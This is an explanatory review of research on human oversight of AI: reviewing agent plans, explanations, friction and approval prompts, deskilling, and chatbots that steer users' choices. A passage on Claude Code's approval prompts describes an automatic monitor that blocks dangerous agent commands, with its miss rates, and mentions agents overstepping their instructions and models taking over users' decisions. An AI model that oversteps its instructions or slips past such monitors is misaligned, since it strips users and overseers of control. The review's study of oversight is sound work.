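### Checking the plan first

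People might find mistakes more easily in a plan than in finished work, because a plan is shorter. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as setting alarms or paying a credit card bill. Three tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. One group could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

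Participants mostly trusted the plans, whether or not they were good. Depending on the task and group, only 3% to 27% said they didn't trust a flawed plan to produce the right outcome. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

This measure makes people look somewhat worse than they were. It counted any flaw in a plan, but the flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so it wasn't foolish to trust it. A currency exchange task gives a fairer test. The plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one, and the result was always wrong unless someone fixed the plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, fewer than half the participants distrusted the result.

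Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. The success rate for the alarms was 95% when the agent worked alone and 75% when people could edit only the plan. Approving each action clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% with full automation to only 23% when people checked the actions.

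Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time on its own and 56% of the time when people could edit its plan and correct its actions. Being involved also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared, and current agents write much better plans. That makes the harmful edits more relevant, because a change is more likely to make a good plan worse. But some of the damage may have come from the study's rigid format, which required each main step to correspond to exactly one action. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. The developers were in a much better position because they planned work on their own projects and could start again whenever they liked.

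### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot's answer to a factual question should be easier to check than an agent's work. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a fictional chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know the error rate. Each answer came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, links to real and mostly accurate sources, both, or neither.

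| Theta's answer came with | Share who accepted a right answer | Share who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

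Sources would probably have helped more if more people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. More careful people may click more, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Most people who opened a link to reliable information still went along with the wrong answer.

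Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on just three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This is a good idea, though better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

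The best display also depends on how often the system is right. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are correct. Using the unrounded figures from the experiment, the share of questions that people would get right is:

sources only: 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)

sources and explanation: 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*)

Adding an explanation to the sources helps people answer more accurately once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of the questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources only. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would get 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, because people would presumably trust such a reliable system more than they trusted Theta. But they raise the possibility that a reviewer makes the result worse.

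### When reviewers make things worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

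Other researchers sometimes misquote this result. The experiments found that people did better at their tasks with AI than alone, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, write that such teams do worse "than either alone". The mistake is understandable, because the original paper's discussion section contains a similar sentence, although its results section is clear.

One team in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also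 better at knowing when to overrule it.

The averages fit this explanation. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). This weakens the case for human review, because AI now outperforms people at more and more tasks. However, the experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare but very serious mistake.

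Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers, found the same pattern with generative AI. People working with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the analysis included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

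People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This somewhat supports the view that designers should redesign the work, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The two analyses disagree about explanations, which made no significant difference in the older experiments but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the newer ones. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 result, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results when participants found out whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, but the idea makes sense. People can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which ones misled them,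 and Theta's users got no such feedback.

### Would better models make review unnecessary?

For tasks with a fixed right answer, better models weaken the case for having a person check everything, partly because reviewers get more chances to overrule a correct answer.

But many tasks people give to agents have no fixed answer. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found, as people had in the DuetUI design sessions. Some added dishes once they had read the menu. One asked for a comparison of several sellers instead when the main restaurant's website had technical problems. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest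 price or weekend prices only. No model, however capable, can determine which of these a user wants if she hasn't decided yet.

The agent could ask the user clarifying questions. Participants liked it when Magentic-UI did this, especially if it could combine the questions into a single interruption. But the agent can't ask about daily prices before it finds out that they vary, and if it asked about every small choice, users would soon stop reading the questions.

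The list of assumptions is a promising compromise, because it shows users what the agent decided for them without interrupting them. Six of the 12 people who tried the three displays praised it. In the final study, three participants would have changed some of the agent's assumptions. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that users lived in Washington State when they asked about a children's museum, but not when they asked about the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's site showed the residents' price only after visitors ticked a box. A local family would get the wrong total for the aquarium, even though neither assumption is an error.

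Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that review will probably remain critical even as models improve. This is convincing for work that depends on the user's preferences. Even if the press officer's agent one day writes a recall notice with no factual errors, the notice might open with the company's quick response when she would rather open with the danger, and she might realize that only when she reads it. People may also be better at reviewing work for preferences than for errors, since choosing between average and weekend prices takes less expertise than finding a bug, but the three studies didn't test that.

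## Does slowing users down make them check more carefully?

Better displays did little to help people catch mistakes, so some designers try to make people check more carefully by adding friction, which means steps that deliberately slow users down. Weisz and colleagues recommend friction as a remedy for overreliance. But friction interrupts people, and Simkute and colleagues list interruptions among the reasons people lose productivity with generative AI.

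A step that slows users down can waste time and still prevent a serious mistake. In the experiments so far, such steps have mostly made people accept less of what an AI offers. They reject more bad advice, but often some good advice too, so their decisions rarely improve overall.

### Four kinds of friction

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Because careful thinking takes effort, people tend to form a general impression of how good an AI is instead of judging each suggestion. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step at the moment of decision that tries to break this habit. Designers can slow users down in several ways:

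- *Deciding first.* The user commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's answer then can't anchor hers, and if the two differ, she has a reason to find out why.
- *Delay.* The user waits for the AI's answer and, ideally, forms a guess that she can compare with it. In a variant, the answer appears only if she asks for it, because people may pay more attention to advice they requested.
- *Questions.* At an important moment, the system asks something like "what evidence would change your mind?", an example from Mitchell and colleagues. The user has to put into words a reason that she might otherwise never have considered.
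- *Required approval.* An agent stops until the user says yes, which gives her a last chance to prevent something irreversible.

Approval requires the least thought of these because users can give it with a single click. It is also by far the most common kind in today's agents.

### Carbohydrates and a fake AI

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions, a technique from medicine, to AI. In their online experiment, 199 people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photos of meals and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. An AI suggested replacements and explained them. The researchers simulated this AI so that they could make it wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, by having it overlook the main source of carbohydrates.

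Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others added friction: people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button to see the suggestion. A sixth version had no AI.

| | No AI | AI without friction | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
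| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than those who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Friction didn't improve performance across all questions. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without friction and 67% with it, according to a rough calculation from the rounded published averages. This suggests that people with friction also rejected some good advice. The three friction designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

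Buçinca and colleagues also report, on limited evidence, that people disliked the designs that worked best. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system averaged 3.62 with friction and 3.78 without, which is not a significant difference. Participants found the friction designs more complex, but no more difficult. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. Perhaps they liked it less because they had noticed its mistakes.

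Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Among people high in this trait, friction reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers therefore warn that friction may widen the gap between the two groups. This warning is reasonable but far from established, because they tested each group separately and didn't test the difference between them. Friction also raised the share who found the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

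All of this evidence comes from people making a quick choice from a list, with a fake AI that generated nothing. Even with such decision aids, the effect doesn't always appear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of friction did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### With a language model, a plain warning did best

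Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a similar test with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Four hundred people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

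One group got plain advice. The others got one of these changes:

- *Disclaimer.* Every answer ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- *Highlighting.* Red and pink marked the words that the model had been less sure of when it wrote them.
- *Implicit answer.* The advice gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so people had to work it out.

The researchers counted only the cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer, because nobody has to choose between two answers that agree. They then divided the share of people who followed right advice by the share who followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. On the logic questions, the results were:

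| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have made people ignore more good advice, although that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and none of the changes did so in the jar task. In that task, leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all toward good advice from 91% to 67% and nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice.

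It would be surprising if a one-line reminder were the best form of friction, since it requires almost no effort from the reader. The researchers compared this ratio with plain advice twelve times, across tasks and definitions of "following", so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

The best choice also depends on how often the model is right, as with the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested. Based on the figures in the table, hiding the answer helps people decide correctly whether to follow the advice only if less than about 70% of the advice that contradicts them is right. Many current models would be well above that level on questions like these, so friction that made sense in 2024 might now make results worse.

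Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing any advice. People who then got plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answer, so committing to an answer first offers limited protection. This is probably because the questions were hard. On their own, people got only 36% of the logic questions right, compared with 20% from guessing, so they had little reason to trust their first answer. The carbohydrate question was easier to judge without help, which may be why friction worked better there.

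### Questions about the AI's plan

In longer work, people have to judge more than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft based on it, both written by GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

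Before giving feedback, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions, so the experiment leaves open whether either kind of question is better than none.

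In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's traits and for the tasks, looking for assumptions made accurate feedback less likely than having no question. The ranking of all four groups is the exact reverse of the ranking in the first analysis, and the difference between flawed and sound drafts is reversed too. An adjustment like this shouldn't reverse all of these results, so the two analyses can't both be right as published. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in the second one. If they did, the second analysis would favor the assumptions question quite strongly.

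People's opinions of the questions were a poor guide to their behavior. They rated both questions together as the most helpful, although this combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, nobody thought that having no questions best supported critical thinking.

Two smaller studies of "provocations", in which an AI criticizes its own suggestions or proposes alternatives, have the same problem, because neither measured how many wrong suggestions people accepted. *It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations with 24 people who were drawing up shortlists, and reports that they thought more critically about their choices. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier and Forlizzi, 2026) found encouraging reactions to two prototypes, one for interpreting art and one for privacy in AI products. *Measuring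 and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do rather than feel, and by that standard neither study shows that provocations reduce it.

### A mirror for writers

A gentler approach shows people how they are using AI and lets them carry on. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first measured how much an AI suggestion affects people who don't simply copy it. In their study, 47 people wrote about a short story with and without a suggestion. Their texts resembled the suggestion more in vocabulary, structure and tone when they had seen it, although the effects on vocabulary and structure were small. The influence was strongest when the AI gave a complete answer and weaker when it gave bullet points, but these formats were used for different tasks, which may explain part of the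 difference.

They then built a text editor with a row of bars beside the draft. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and the bars rise as the draft becomes more similar to it. Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to keep the bars low, while another looked at them and concluded that he or she "could rely more" on the AI.

That second reaction is a good reason to inform people instead of blocking them, because the right amount of AI text depends on the writer's purpose. A student who has to show her own reasoning should use less AI text than a press officer writing a routine announcement. But the bars don't show whether a sentence is true, and a writer can lower them by swapping in synonyms, which takes effort but not much thought. The trial suggests that people notice the bars and respond to them, but with four students and no comparison group, it can't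 show that they check the AI's text any better.

### Approval prompts in daily use

The most widespread friction today is the approval prompt in coding agents. Until 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

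If 97% of an agent's commands are harmless, a user who reads every prompt carefully would still approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To test whether people reject the harmful ones, Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command that would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

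This is probably the best evidence so far for Mitchell and colleagues' claim that repeated approvals wear people down, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. People who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that the results support. Still, even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

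Anthropic's solution is a second AI model that decides which actions may go ahead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic has made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to prompting the user for approval.

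The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Would fewer prompts protect people better?

If each prompt makes people less attentive to the next one, asking less often should help. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of requests to carry out single actions. People clearly engage more with plans, which they see less often and which affect more of the work. However, users probably reject many of these plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. The rejections show that users steer the agent when it presents a plan, which is good for their agency, but not that they would notice a harmful step.

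Even early in a session, testers in the experiment missed about five in six dangerous commands. This suggests that showing people fewer prompts might bring them back to that level, but won't by itself make them good at catching such commands.

The testers also did not make up for the weaknesses of the automatic check. They caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both for every action would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have prompted the user at every step.

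So a person's attention is more useful where she has information that the check lacks. Anthropic found that when the check missed a real case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) may mean only the copies on her own computer, not those she shares with colleagues. Only she knows which she meant. She can easily answer a question about this, and she is unlikely to approve it by reflex, especially if she has to choose between two options.

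The press officer's agent could likewise check the addresses automatically and ask her once, before sending anything, whether the recall notice should also go to journalists in countries where the company never sold the bike. Asking at that point would also reduce the damage that worries Simkute and colleagues, because the question comes between two parts of the task. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more mistakes with a few prompts of this kind than with many routine ones. The case for using a few is good, but it combines results from several settings.

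### When friction is worth the trouble

Friction seems most useful when the AI is often wrong and the user knows enough to do better without it. The carbohydrate task met both conditions. When the AI is usually right, or the user knows too little to do better alone, friction wastes time and may lead the user to reject good advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggested an adaptive system that adds friction only when it is likely to improve the final decision. That would largely avoid these problems, but only if the system can predict when its advice is likely to be wrong.

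None of these experiments lasted long enough to show that the benefit persists. People spent about 10 minutes on the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 15 on the one with meals, and an hour on the one with plans, and there were no follow-up sessions. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it, just as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Some friction may instead teach people a lasting habit of checking. But the only data here on the effect of repeated prompts come from Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer than a third as many dangerous commands after 50 prompts as they had at the start.

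## Does regular AI use weaken the skills oversight needs?

A tired reviewer usually recovers overnight. It would be more serious if months of working with AI left people less able to recognize a mistake even when they are rested and paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues think this is already happening, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. But the research they cite covers several different effects:

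- *Less effort.* People think less while they do a task with AI.
- *Less learning.* They learn less from the task than they would have learned by doing it themselves.
- *Lost skill.* They get worse at something they could already do.
- *Influence.* The AI shapes what they believe or choose.

Regular AI use could reduce people's effort, their learning or the skills they already have, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, someone who adds up a bill with a calculator makes less effort but doesn't forget how to add. The best experiment supports the claim that AI use reduces learning, though it lasted only about an hour. Studies of lost skill have mixed results, and none of the studies below follows regular AI users to see whether they later miss errors.

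### Less effort, by people's own account

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each. They also rated whether AI had made it easier or harder to do mental activities such as breaking down a problem or judging quality.

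They reported critical thinking in 555 of the tasks (59%), and said it generally took less effort with AI. People were less likely to report critical thinking if they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more likely to report it if they were more confident in their own ability.

The survey can't show that trust in AI makes people think less. People may trust it most with easy tasks that need little thought, and the analysis controlled for the type of task but not its difficulty or importance. The data are also self-reported. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time, and it is harder to judge how critically one has been thinking.

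Much of the thinking participants described was itself oversight. In their written answers, 125 people mentioned checking output against clear criteria, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. One teacher noticed that a generated picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that effort shifts from doing the task to overseeing the AI. If so, a person could put in less effort overall and still check the result well.

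Mitchell and colleagues also cite an EEG study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which recorded electrical activity in essay writers' brains and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who wrote with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this "initial evidence" that the cognitive downside "may be measurable". Their caution is justified because someone who has a model draft an essay does less of the work, so we would expect different brain activity even if the person's abilities hadn't changed. The result fits the claim about effort best. Researchers would have to test people on checking essays to find out whether they had become worse at it.

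### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning directly. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and debugging (finding out why code fails).

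The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was statistically significant and fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.74). People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. This result was exploratory, but it may be because programmers without AI had more practice fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material that was later on the quiz. Debugging is also the skill a reviewer needs most when an AI's code is wrong.

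Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
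| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts would probably learn more than average without AI too, so this result doesn't show that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things. A fair test would randomly assign people to different ways of using it. The groups are also tiny, and the newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that the best result comes from two people.

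The recordings also show nine people typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took about as long as the people without AI but scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted. The added friction didn't help them learn, probably because copying code takes time but little thought.

*Engineer's Codex* raises two further objections. The first is that the quiz left out writing code, where AI helps most, and so favored the group without it. This matters little for oversight, because a reviewer mainly needs to read code and find its faults. The second, stronger objection is that the study measured what people remember from a short tutorial, which is hardly "skill formation". Nobody tested the programmers again a week later, so those who had used AI might have caught up the next time they needed Trio. The programmers also earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible,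 so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again.

A chat assistant still requires its user to write questions and put the code together. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more because they require less of the user. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't include an agent.

At work, people may also get less practice at some of these skills. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared programming with and without AI on 26 points. With AI, they reported using a debugger less, reading less documentation, having less control over the design of their code, and losing track more often of what the code was supposed to do. They reported no real change in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems on their own. If these reports are accurate, developers are losing only some of their practice.

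### Losing a skill people already had

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and concerns AI that detects things, not generative AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

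Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. The data covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

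If AI caused the whole decline, these doctors became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma when working without it. But the study compared two periods, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

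A more recent Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 millimeters:

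| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The results for the less experienced group are less certain because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

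Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they tested people. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone, so the loss may be temporary. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less when the AI is on. Perhaps they keep looking this way for a while after it is switched off, which would be a habit they can correct rather than a lost ability.

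Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI. It didn't improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it. People who ignore a tool don't lose much skill by having it. Both explanations fit the data. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their different results are unlikely to come from a rivalry between groups of researchers.

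Some evidence even suggests that AI can teach the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with detection AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between them could easily explain the result.

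If the loss is real but temporary, doctors could remedy it fairly simply by doing some examinations without AI, just as Bainbridge's operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The implications of these studies for generative AI are less clear. Finding a polyp mostly means looking in the right place for a familiar shape. The manager needs to know something about the charity's finances to catch the wrong donation total in its annual report. She may lose that knowledge more slowly than a doctor loses the skill of finding polyps, or she may never learn it if an AI always prepares the figures.

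### Influence on beliefs and choices

People can keep all their skills and still let an AI decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

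A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such a distortion. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages the AI had drafted.

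These are rough estimates. On a test set, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale. The count of actual harm is probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind.

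The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The lower rate doesn't show that programmers oversee AI well, because the study first filtered out purely technical conversations and didn't measure oversight failures such as accepting a faulty function.

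Users often liked the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many of them said so. But ratings were above average when there were signs that users had adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed and that ratings are least useful for detecting distortions users can't see.

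In Sharma and colleagues' account, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act according to their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, isn't disempowered. The skills needed for oversight usually meet this condition. A reviewer who can no longer read code can't judge for herself whether the AI's code is right, and has to trust tests or the AI itself.

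### The same chat window with a different model

Design principles mostly concern what appears on the screen, but Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that the model's behavior matters just as much. Suppose the press officer asks her AI tool whether the company should apologize for the faulty brake levers. One model advises against it and writes a statement without an apology. Another explains the possible harms and benefits of apologizing, asks what the company wants to say to people who were hurt, and drafts what she decides. Both could have the same text box, edit button and draft history, but with the first model she has to notice that a decision was made for her.

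Training can favor either kind of behavior. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict how much people will like an answer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would reward answers that take over the user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The larger the set, the more the model's scores influenced which answer was picked.

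The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The preference model didn't push Claude toward or away from taking over decisions, although users' ratings might suggest it would push toward it. This is slightly reassuring about the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear, in which careless approvals train agents that are harder to oversee. But the researchers chose difficult prompts, so the test can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The test also involved conversations rather than an agent's requests for approval.

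A model that hands every decision back to the user would be a bad assistant. Most people who ask for a shorter paragraph just want the model to shorten it. Sharma and colleagues say that when someone is in acute crisis, the model should put safety before empowerment. The model itself has to recognize which decisions the user would want to make herself, because a button can't do this.

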